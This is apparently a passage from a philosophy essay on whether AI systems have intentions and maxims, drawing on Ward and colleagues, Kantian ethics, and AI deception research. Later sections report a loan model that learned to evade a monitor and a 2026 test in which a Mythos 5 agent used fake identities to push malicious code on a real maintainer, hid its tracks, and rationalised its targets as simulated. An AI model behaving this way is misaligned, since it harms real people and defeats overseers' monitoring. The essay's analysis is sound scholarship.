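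The purpose of the billing program's surcharge is easy to find if somebody at the company chose four cents because customers would not notice. That person has a maxim, and it fails the test. If training produced the surcharge and nobody at the company knew about it, the tester can still show that the policy would not raise revenue if it were a publicly known law. But unless there is evidence that the program adds the four cents to raise revenue, the tester has supplied that purpose.

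## A recommender system and the intentions its objective gives it

A tester can investigate why a billing program adds four cents to every invoice by changing the circumstances. If the program stops adding the four cents when new contracts bring in the same revenue without them, it was probably adding them for the revenue. Ward and colleagues base a definition of intention on this idea. Their main example is a recommender system, a program that chooses what an app shows each user, with the objective of getting the user to watch. This objective gives the system a purpose, so the mere-means test can be applied even if the system has no maxim.

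### How to tell a means from a side effect

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends their growth.

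In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose Bob values the payout at 100 and the trouble of starting the fire at −10. Burning the garage is then worth 90 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

- If we guarantee the payout even when Bob leaves the garage alone, leaving it alone is worth 100. This is at least as good as burning it, so Bob intends to get the payout.
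- If we guarantee the destruction of Alice's car instead, leaving the garage alone is still worth 0. Bob would still start the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

The garage's destruction is a means to getting his money. If lightning were about to burn it down, Bob would get the money without striking a match. We need this distinction to decide whether an agent uses somebody. Bob wrongs Alice, but he doesn't use her, because nothing about her or her car helps him get paid.

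The definition also covers intermediate steps. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. It intends each of these steps, because if somebody guaranteed one of them, the robot could skip it and still fetch the coffee. AI safety researchers call these steps instrumental goals. The robot doesn't use a person by stopping them from reaching the switch, because that person is only an obstacle. But if it faked a fault so that a passing colleague fetched the beans, it would use her, because it would intend her help to contribute to getting the coffee.

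People often act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and who would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. Their full definition therefore lets us guarantee several outcomes together. Let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative policy, U the agent's utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

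expected U under π ≤ expected U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. Without the last condition, we could add the charity's newsletter, which the donor never wanted, and it would count as intended.

### Intention in criminal law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. An algorithm directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

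- It could have acted otherwise.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, its action can cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause the result.

Ashton also lists capacities that an agent must have before the question of intention arises, including plans, preferences about the state of the world, and a causal model for predicting the results of its own actions. An agent can intend an unlikely result, as an assassin does when he takes a very long shot and hits his target. An agent also intends the means it uses to reach its goal. An English court found, for example, that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official.

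The second half of the last condition is much too broad for the mere-means test, because it turns almost any side effect that an agent foresees and could avoid into a direct intention. Bob could have left his garage alone, and he knew that this was less likely to destroy Alice's car, so on this definition he directly intends to destroy the car.

Ashton doesn't need that clause to hold agents responsible for side effects, because the law has a separate category for them. An agent *obliquely* intends a side effect if the side effect is almost certain to occur once the agent achieves its aim. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. Ward and colleagues define only direct intention, so by their definition he does not intend the passengers' deaths. A court still has good reason to convict him of murder. But the narrower definition is better for identifying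 whom he uses, because the passengers' deaths do nothing to get him the money.

### A user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues revise a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). The earlier definition has two stages. An agent intends to *influence* something, such as whether a user watches, if some alternative action would be at least as good provided that thing still turned out as it would under the agent's own action. The agent intends to *bring about* a particular outcome if, in addition, it considers that outcome possible and no other possible outcome is better for it.

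The second stage gives the wrong result if users sometimes fall asleep with the app running and this gives the system its highest score. The system influences what users do, and falling asleep is the best possible outcome, so the definition implies that the system intends users to fall asleep, even though it can't make them do so. The definition also implies that the system does not intend the watching it brings about by choosing videos.

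Ward and colleagues repair this by dropping the requirement that the outcome be the best one and letting us guarantee an outcome in only some *settings*. A setting fixes everything that chance decides, such as the user's taste and whether he will fall asleep. If he will fall asleep whatever the app shows, guaranteeing that he does makes no alternative better, so the smallest set excludes that setting. Ward and colleagues prove that, under the new definition, an agent intends only outcomes that its decision causes according to its own model of the world.

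They also keep the earlier definition's rule that what an agent intends depends on which alternatives we compare with its choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays 1,000 dollars and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would pay the same and please his parents. If we compare his choice with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

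### Two policies with the same score

In Ward and colleagues' recommender, each user prefers comedy or drama, with probability 0.5 for each, and the system can tell which. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches his preference. The system's utility is 1 if he watches and 0 if he does not. They also describe a hypothetical user whom addictive material does not tempt, and who watches only what he prefers. The average scores are:

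| Policy | Ordinary user | User who cannot be tempted |
|---|---|---|
| Show what the user prefers | 1 | 1 |
| Show addictive material | 1 | 0 |
| Always show comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always show the wrong genre | 0 | 0 |

For ordinary users, the helpful policy and the addictive policy score equally well on the objective. The helpful policy would score higher only if some users could resist temptation.

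Ward and colleagues say that a system following the addictive policy intends the user to watch, because if he were certain to watch, any other policy would do just as well. This is right if we compare the addictive policy with always showing the wrong genre. But the helpful policy already scores 1 without any guarantee, so the smallest set of outcomes that must be guaranteed for it to do as well is empty. The system therefore intends the user to watch, but it intends nothing by showing him addictive material instead of what he likes.

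The tie is also easily broken. Suppose the system guesses the user's preference correctly with probability p, and a share q of users cannot be tempted. The helpful policy then scores p and the addictive policy scores 1 − q, and neither score includes the users' welfare. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.05, the scores are 0.90 and 0.95, and a system that maximises its score will show addictive material. If q rises to 0.2, the addictive policy scores 0.80 and the system will show people what they like.

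### Whether either policy uses the viewer merely as a means

If we accept this definition of intention, both policies use the viewer, because the system intends him to take part by watching. A cinema also uses its audience in this sense, and there is nothing wrong with that.

A viewer who wants a comedy and gets one can share the immediate end, his watching, and can close the app if he changes his mind. On O'Neill's and Korsgaard's accounts, the helpful policy therefore seems not to use him merely as a means. Kleingeld's account is harder to satisfy because it requires the recommender to make its use of him conditional on his consent as a matter of principle, and the recommender does not. It gives him what he wants, but hooking him would serve its objective just as well, so it resembles the dictator whose prisoner happens to be willing.

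How we judge the addictive policy depends a lot on how the addiction works. Suppose a man who badly needs to sleep before an early shift opens the app at eleven for one short clip and watches until two. He will not give up the end of getting enough sleep, so he cannot rationally share the system's end of keeping him watching. He is free to close the app, but that freedom gives him little protection if the material weakens his ability to do what he has decided. Another viewer, a woman at home with flu, may want this material because it will make the afternoon pass quickly. The system has the same policy and the same score in both cases, but only the woman agrees to what it does. An objective that counts only watching therefore leaves out most of the facts a Kantian would need to know.

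Whether the system intends the craving or merely foresees it can depend on the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this kind of dependence with a version of the trolley problem in which one person's body on a looping side track stops the trolley before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting that person and for the person's death, whoever pulls the lever intends the hitting but not the death. If, in the model, the death itself stops the trolley, whoever pulls the lever intends the death.

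The recommender's model has no variable for craving. If we add one between the addictive material and the watching, the system intends the craving as a means, since a viewer who already craved the app would watch whatever it showed. If we then add the viewer's regret the next morning as an effect of the craving, the regret is a side effect. But if we combine craving and regret into one variable called "harm", the system intends the harm.

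Under Ward and colleagues' main definition, the relevant variables are those in the agent's own model of the world. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill him in this way. Similarly, a system that represents only videos and viewing times may not intend any craving it causes. The company's engineers could intend it if they had read about compulsive viewing and picked the material for that reason.

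Before training a system, an engineer can use its objective to check whether it could intend a given outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. They also prove that, for every diagram with such a path, some choice of numbers makes the agent intend the outcome. An engineer who includes craving in the diagram will find a path from the system's choice, through craving, to its score. She cannot tell from the diagram alone whether the system will intend craving, but she can change the objective so that it no longer rewards it. This early check is probably the best reason to examine objectives as well as policies. If she finds the path and leaves it in place, she can no longer claim that the system's behavior was unforeseeable.

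### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Outsiders usually cannot read a system's beliefs or utility function, so Ward and colleagues also define a behavioural version of intention. It requires only that the system change its policy when we hold the outcome in question fixed. They prove that the two versions agree if the system chooses the best policy after any change to its environment and prefers one policy to another only if the first is strictly better.

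The recommender with tied policies does not meet the second condition. If the viewer is certain to watch, all material scores 1, so the system may keep showing addictive material, and a tester might wrongly conclude that it never intended him to watch. A small penalty for showing addictive material would make the test more reliable. In the example above, a penalty of 0.01 would lower the score for addictive material from 0.95 to 0.94, which is still higher than the 0.90 for other material, so the system would still show it. Once the viewer is certain to watch, addictive material scores 0.99 and anything else scores 1, so a system that intends him to watch will switch.

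Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. One agent was trained on the standard levels, where the coin is always at the far right. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It did the same with the coin directly in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did go after the coin, and it stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it. They conclude that this agent did intend to get the coin.

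They add that the first agent's behaviour shows only that the coin was not a *sufficient* reason for running to the end. Ruling out the coin as one of several reasons would require testing every minimal set of outcomes that includes it, which is not feasible in practice.

They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a scenario, added a remark that fixed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its answer changed:

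- A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin.
- GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it simply agreed, but if he had mentioned an apple, it went on hinting.
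- In a variant, the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered him towards "monkey" and, once he had said it, moved on to "banana".
- GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused.

Ward and colleagues take the first three results as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help, to say "banana", and to say "monkey" as a step towards saying "banana". The apple is a useful control because it shows that mentioning a food is not enough to stop the hints. The aspirin example has no such control. The paper prints single conversations and does not report how often GPT-4 answered in each way, so these results show only that it can answer in these ways.

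The fourth result shows how the test can fail. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make C-4, because it stopped translating once he had that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, naming it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. On either explanation, the remark did more than guarantee an outcome. This is hard to avoid with a language model, because the tester changes the circumstances by adding words, which can also change how the model interprets the request.

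### An intention is less than a principle

A Kantian can accept all these results and still deny that the recommender has a maxim. A system can have an intention in Ward and colleagues' sense without representing any principle and without the ability to reject incentives, which the incorporation thesis requires. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural version may apply to any system that adapts when its environment changes. For example, a thermostat seems to intend the room to be warm, because it leaves the heating off if the room is warm anyway.

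Suppose a building's control system learns that a crowded lobby needs less heating, and it starts delaying the lifts on cold mornings, which keeps people in the lobby. If the lobby will be warm anyway, it runs the lifts on time. It therefore intends people's presence to contribute to its end, and they have no say. On an account that asks only whether the other person could avert the use by dissenting, the system appears to use them merely as means. Anyone who finds this absurd needs a stricter notion of intention, or an account of the wrong that requires a maxim.

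Ashton's list of capacities is stricter, because it requires a causal model and plans. It would exclude the thermostat and perhaps some much more capable systems. In an earlier preprint, *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law* (2020), he discusses *model-free* systems, which learn what to do in each situation without learning a model of the world. He thinks most people would judge that such a program intends to complete each level of Pac-Man, although it only reacts to its input and does not really foresee what its moves will cause. If courts insist on foresight, some designs will never count as intending to break any law, and their owners may escape liability.

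Ashton (2021) allows that even model-free systems plan implicitly, because the reward they expect already reflects how desirable later states are. This offers a reply to a sceptic who argues that the recommender, if model-free, does not intend anyone to watch. We should require evidence that the system treats an action as a way of getting something. If it changes its behaviour once it has that thing, that is some evidence, even without an explicit plan. Such evidence supports the claim that the system intends an outcome, which is all that the accounts based on refusal need. It doesn't show that the system accepts the principle of hooking people to make them watch, or that it could reject that principle.

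### The company's purpose and the system's

Somebody at the company decided that the recommender should score 1 when a user watches. One might therefore object that the purpose is the company's and that we are only attributing it to the machine. *Machine Intentions* describes an argument of this kind, that a machine has at most an agency derived from its designer's, even when its behavior surprises the designer. The argument assumes that designers' ambitions confer intentions on machines.

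However, a goal's origin doesn't settle whose goal it is. Ward and colleagues' test can give different answers for the company and the system. Suppose every user has paid for ten years in advance and nothing else about the app earns money. The company no longer cares whether anyone watches, so it intended the revenue, with watching as a means to it. The recommender keeps choosing videos as before because its objective doesn't include payment. If an engineer then guarantees that users will watch and the system changes what it shows, this suggests that getting users to watch was the system's own goal.

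The courts have faced a simpler version of this problem. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Ashton summarises, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Its programmer had set the extreme price nine months earlier so that the program could operate without market data, and an error at the exchange created that situation. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether the seller knew the buyers were mistaken. It reasoned that because the programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, it should look at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. Nobody could establish that he knew buyers would accept such a price only by mistake, so the court rejected the exchange's argument that the contract was void.

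That approach works because the programmer chose the price himself. Determinism doesn't seem to be what matters. A trained recommender that has stopped learning can also give the same output for the same input, but its engineers may have no idea what it will show a particular user. If the court looked only at their intentions, it might find that nobody intended what the system did.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to prevent this result. They hold that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, and that basing liability on intention might therefore shield the use of AI programs from liability. They recommend objective standards instead, under which a victim could have a claim even if nobody has settled what a recommender intends. But a company, like the careless mine owner, can fall below a reasonable standard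 of care without using anybody, so a finding of liability would not show that it treated its viewers merely as means.

To apply the mere-means test to the company, we need to know why it chose watch time, because the formula that gives 1 for watching and 0 for not watching is the same whatever the reason. If its managers wanted people to enjoy the app, treated watching as a rough sign of enjoyment, and would have changed the objective on learning about the man who watched until two, they were at worst careless. If they knew about him and kept the objective because people like him watch the most advertisements, they intended his craving as a means to revenue.

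### When training produces a different goal

The recommender may not pursue the objective its engineers gave it, although we have assumed so far that it does. In the CoinRun experiments, two agents were trained to reach a coin, but one learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during its training. This difference came from the training levels, so nobody could have found it by reading the objective.

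Something similar could happen to a recommender. Suppose that in its training data, the videos people watched longest nearly always opened with someone shouting, and the system learned to pick videos that open that way. It would earn a high score as long as the pattern held. If shouting stopped being popular and the system kept recommending these videos to people who immediately closed the app, we would have reason to doubt that it had ever intended anyone to watch. Without that intention, it would not be using its viewers, although the company might still be using them through it.

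More recent agents make it easier to believe that a trained system has some goal. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experimental evidence that autonomous AI agents persist in goals and develop strategies that no one specified. They propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without giving the system legal personhood. Such evidence counts against the claim that AI systems intend nothing. But persistence alone doesn't show which goal a system is pursuing, since the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was persistent too.

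The objective is evidence of what a system intends, and it is stronger evidence when the system has also pursued that objective in situations unlike its training. A tester could give the recommender videos in which shouting no longer goes along with watching, and see whether it favors the videos with shouting or the ones people watch. But she would first have to think of shouting, and a trained system may have picked up a pattern that nobody has thought to test.

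## Language models that state maxims for what they do

Outsiders usually have to infer a recommender's purpose from what it shows people, but anyone can ask a language model why it did something. Its answer often has the parts of a Kantian maxim: a circumstance, an action and a purpose. If the answer is reliable, it supplies the purpose that a policy leaves out.

### The universal law test without a moral agent

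Sanwoolu (2025), a philosopher at the University of Kansas, accepts that no AI system is a moral agent in Kant's sense but argues that developers can hold a system to the universal law test. Her opponents, including Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, think duty-based ethics applies only to moral agents. Sanwoolu replies that the test can constrain what a system does without anyone holding the system accountable. A child who never lies because a parent forbids it is not yet a moral agent, but the child's conduct still fits a moral principle.

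She chooses the universal law test because Kant's other formulas refer to rational wills and humanity. Kant regarded the formulas as versions of one principle, so she expects this one to give the same verdicts. That seems optimistic, since McDonald designed the case of the locked self-driving car to pass a universal law test while treating someone merely as a means.

Sanwoolu spends more time on how to form the maxim. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy objects that Kant's test applies to maxims already formulated and does not tell us which facts to include. Causing someone pain is wrong, but it may not be wrong if the pain is a lawful punishment. It is wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person, so anyone who leaves out that person's innocence tests the wrong maxim.

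Sanwoolu answers that Kantians rely on practical judgment, which connects a particular case with a general rule and can revise the rule in light of the case. Suppose someone who promised Toby 5,000 dollars under duress starts with the maxim of always keeping promises. She notices the threat and revises the maxim to permit breaking promises made under duress. She then tests the revised maxim, and it passes.

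Sanwoolu thinks that AI systems lack practical judgment, but that the transformer, the design behind most language models, performs an equivalent function. A transformer uses self-attention to weigh how much each word in a text matters to interpreting the others. This lets a model treat "lies" differently in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down". Sanwoolu compares this to bringing a particular case under the right general concept.

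The comparison covers only part of practical judgment. A model has to identify which sense of "lies" is meant before it can apply a rule about lying, but this isn't enough to determine which facts about Toby's promise matter. A better test would change the facts one at a time. A model with something like practical judgment should revise its maxim when the story mentions a threat, but not when it mentions Toby's green shirt.

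Even a model that passed the test might only be repeating what it had read. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses this difficulty, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Promises made under duress are a standard topic in moral philosophy, so an invented, unfamiliar case would be a better test.

### Four maxims for one oven

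In 2024, Sanwoolu tried the idea on Gemini, Google's language model. She told it that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven. She asked it to imagine itself as a Kantian and state Harry's maxim and whether it could be universalised. Then she asked for other possible maxims.

| Maxim Gemini suggested for Harry | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| Use an inefficient oven to bake bread, even though it wastes energy and resources | Fails |
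| Use whatever appliances are available, however inefficient, to achieve one's goals | Probably fails |
| Use this inefficient oven because one cannot afford a better one | Passes or fails depending on the framing |
| Use this oven once, while working towards a more sustainable solution | Probably passes |

Sanwoolu criticises Gemini's reasons. Gemini rejected the second maxim by predicting bad results, namely that innovation would stagnate and resources would run out. A Kantian would say that Harry cannot will that everyone act on the maxim, because he would sometimes need the resources they had used up. Sanwoolu thinks Gemini's mention of what Harry can afford simulates sensitivity to a relevant fact but does not show moral deliberation.

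The spread of verdicts is a bigger problem than the reasons. All four maxims fit the prompt's description of Harry, but a careful Kantian would have asked whether he knew the oven was inefficient, could afford another or planned to replace it, none of which is in the prompt. Gemini's first maxim also includes the waste, which may have played no part in Harry's principle if he just wanted bread and used the oven he had.

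Gemini was describing someone else's act, as Powers's machine would when testing Otto's maxims, so the exchange doesn't show that Gemini acts on any maxim. But it suggests a problem for models that explain their own acts. A model that can write four plausible maxims for Harry can probably write four for itself. It could then get past a filter on maxims, like the one imagined for the sales chatbot, by always wording its maxim like the fourth one.

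Sanwoolu suggests training a model by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes an agent's behaviour and infers the goals that would explain it. But a system that observed Kant's fair shopkeeper could still learn to charge his prices and talk about duty while neither duty nor profit affected how it set prices.

### Checking a stated reason

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, regard the chain of thought as useful evidence, though it is not always faithful. They observe that current models struggle to carry out a complicated deception without working it out in writing. An explicit written plan to deceive is therefore good evidence of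 intent. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence of honesty, and it may become weaker still if future models can plan without writing anything down.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, and another copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The researchers deliberately biased the data so that the model earned more reward for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language.

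Suppose one of these summaries warns that an applicant's income is unstable. The apparent maxim is to warn the lender when income is unstable, so that it can avoid bad loans. A tester can check whether this maxim produced the warning by changing only the applicant's nationality. If the warning disappears, the apparent maxim did not produce it on its own.

This check can expose a false maxim without revealing the true one. Smith and colleagues point out that the model might be hiding the role of nationality to fool the monitor, or might have a reflex of describing some nationalities harshly. They would guess the reflex in such a narrow setting. If they are right, the model has a discriminatory policy but no aim of deceiving anyone. Changing the nationality would give the same result under either explanation, so a tester would also have to change the monitor, for example by convincing the model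 that nobody was checking for nationality any more.

Researchers can also look inside a model. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which Li and colleagues found that a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello had developed an internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues also found that interfering with this representation affected the model's behaviour. This is evidence that the model used the representation, which matters because a model may contain information that it never uses.

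To test a stated maxim in this way, researchers would have to find the model's representation of the purpose, alter it and see whether the action changed. This is probably much harder than finding a representation of an Othello board, because researchers know where the pieces are but don't know the model's purpose in advance.

### Whether a language model can intend anything

Some sceptics think that no such experiment could succeed, because a language model has no purposes to find. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, bases an argument of this kind on *intentionality*, the philosophers' term for a mental state's being about something. The thought that there is a dog in the yard is about the dog, and it means something to the person who thinks it. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality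 intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. He argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard actions as their own.
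5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The conclusion is compatible with having intentions, as in the case of the six-year-old who fakes tears. Step 4 is a more serious challenge to the idea that models have maxims, because an agent can hardly adopt a principle about promises if its representations are about promises only because other people interpret them that way.

Keshet supports step 4 by describing how the models work. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. Sampling is why the same prompt can produce different answers, but he denies that it amounts to choosing. A model that writes out its reasoning produces more tokens in the same way. It may also state that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, with no capacity to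 reconcile the two.

He is right that randomness isn't choice. But an operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and this would not settle whether the model had intentions. He also claims, more broadly, that the probabilities fully characterise what the model does. Hooker and Kim's idea that one piece of behaviour can have two explanations is a problem for this claim, because a complete description of someone's neurons wouldn't include their reasons either, and the person could still be acting on them.

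Keshet also describes training as learning to predict human text. This leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced the loan model and rewards models for their own outputs. Rewards don't give a model commitments, but they make it harder to claim that the model has learned only the statistics of language.

Smith and colleagues raise a more modest doubt that is harder to answer. They hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. This turns Dennett's intentional stance into an account of what it is to have a belief. If we know what an agent wants and what it does, we can often infer what it believes, and we can infer its desires or actions from the other two in the same way. For example, if a hungry dog walks past an unguarded sausage, we can infer that it probably hasn't noticed the sausage.

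We are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires, so many combinations of the two fit the same text. Knowing the training objective doesn't narrow them down much. Smith and colleagues compare the objective to genetic fitness, which one could call every animal's goal although animals don't particularly think about it.

A model's beliefs also change with its instructions. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the instruction had probably changed what it believed. When Gemini was given the role of a secret service agent hiding a security breach, it assured the president that all was well and described its own rigid posture as a novelist might. In scenarios like this one, it almost always dropped the role when told that it could stop role-playing. Someone who read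 only the false statements might count both as lies, though Gemini may have sincerely believed it was Qwen and been writing fiction as the agent.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of. On this view, the intention to win someone's approval is whatever state leads a system to take steps that make approval likely, change those steps when they fail, and stop once it has succeeded, so a language model with such a state would have the intention.

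Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But most functionalists also care about what happens between the inputs and outputs. Smith and colleagues mention the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up its replies in an enormous table. Nothing in the table plays the role of an intention, so a functionalist can agree with Keshet that the machine intends nothing, however well it talks. The Othello experiment suggests that at least some transformers do not work this way.

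Keshet also argues that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things its words refer to. He thinks adding images and sound helps only a little. The argument seems weaker for an agent that submits a change to a program, reads somebody's objection and tries again, because its words have consequences it has to deal with.

A functionalist who has shown that a language model has an intention must still show that it has a maxim. Freire and colleagues report the concern that language models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and lack a stable one. This objection is less serious because a maxim need not last for life. Kant's borrower acts on his maxim when he borrows, even if he becomes honest the following week. A model might likewise act on one maxim for the length of a task, while another copy of it acts on a different maxim in a different task. A long task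 with many actions is therefore better evidence of whether a model acts on a maxim than a conversation about ethics.

### The agent and the maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a task of this kind. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August, agents built on seven models made 122 attempts at security challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents went beyond the challenge and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people.

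Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes to the project, to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

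AISI says that nobody instructed the agent to deceive and that deception emerged as a "by-product" of pursuing the task. The record supports calling the deception an intended means, although "by-product" could suggest a side effect. The false identities could help only if the maintainer took them for real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one of them posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

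Smith and colleagues compare the agent with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. The agent, by contrast, changed its tactics when it met suspicion, which suggests that they depended on what other people believed.

If we describe the agent as having an intention, we have reason to expect it to hide what it did when challenged. Keshet could say that the agent only produced text resembling a plan, but that description gives us no particular reason to expect this. Smith and colleagues consider actions that contradict an agent's assertions to be the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. An agent that sets up an account and then presents it as an independent person provides such evidence. None of this shows that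 the agent had commitments in Keshet's sense, but some accounts of using someone require only an intention.

The record supports some descriptions of the agent's purpose better than others:

- **To get the code approved.** This has the best support, because the false identities and the later edits all served it.
- **To solve the challenge.** AISI gives this as the fundamental explanation, and it fits the agent's persistence in looking for a way through. A direct check would be to hand the agent the protected data and see whether it left the maintainer alone, as Ward and colleagues' definition suggests.
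- **To harm the maintainer for its own sake.** Nothing in AISI's account supports this. The agent tried to compromise other people's systems, but apparently as a route to the data.

Difficulty explains only part of the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the intended scope. In others, AISI found that the agent went beyond that scope even when it had the instructions it needed for the intended solution.

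Chance in the sampling doesn't explain the attack either. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. These figures are evidence of the model's policy at that point, but not of its purpose.

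### Whether the agent took the maintainer for a person

If the agent believed that the maintainer was a simulated character in the challenge, its maxim would have been something like "deceive the simulated reviewers in order to reach the data". On Kleingeld's account, it then wasn't using a person merely as a means, just as the woman who mistakes a man for a bag isn't.

AISI was uncertain about this in August. iTnews quotes the agent as writing, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the website that hosted the project. The agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test.

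Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the question by putting Mythos 5 into simulated replications of the original evaluation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

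The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave the model a summary of its actions and either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model's invalid justifications were also one-sided, since it never wrongly argued that a target was real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning.

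These experiments come close to testing a maxim. If the agent attacked only because it believed the target was simulated, convincing it that the target was real should have stopped the attacks. If it attacks just as often without that belief, the simulation, like Otto's dream, seems to be no part of its real maxim. A better statement of the maxim would be "deceive whoever can help me reach the data".

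But the editing may not have changed what the model believed. The model may have disbelieved the new summary, and it would have been right, because the targets in the replications were simulated. It could have noticed signs of this that it never mentioned, in which case its conclusion was true although its justification was invalid. Asking a model directly whether a person is real has a similar weakness, because the question may change what the model believes, and its answer may then not show what it believed while attacking.

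Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This is sensible advice for anyone deciding whether to trust a model, because a model that reaches this convenient conclusion on bad grounds may do so again when it is dealing with a real person. But the advice doesn't establish what the agent believed about the maintainer in July.

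An unreliable explanation does not by itself show that the agent had no maxim. Kant writes in the *Groundwork* that even the most searching self-examination cannot rule out hidden self-love as the motive for an apparently dutiful act. We assume that people have a real maxim behind the flattering one they state, but the sceptic disputes that assumption for the agent.

The accounts therefore disagree about the maintainer. He could refuse the code, and did, but like Kant's lender, he could not refuse the deception because he did not know about it. If using someone merely as a means requires only an intention and a victim with no chance to dissent, the agent tried to use him that way. On Kleingeld's account, the answer also depends on whether the agent had a maxim and whether it took him for a person, and the evidence does not settle either question.

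### Acting on a developer's written principles

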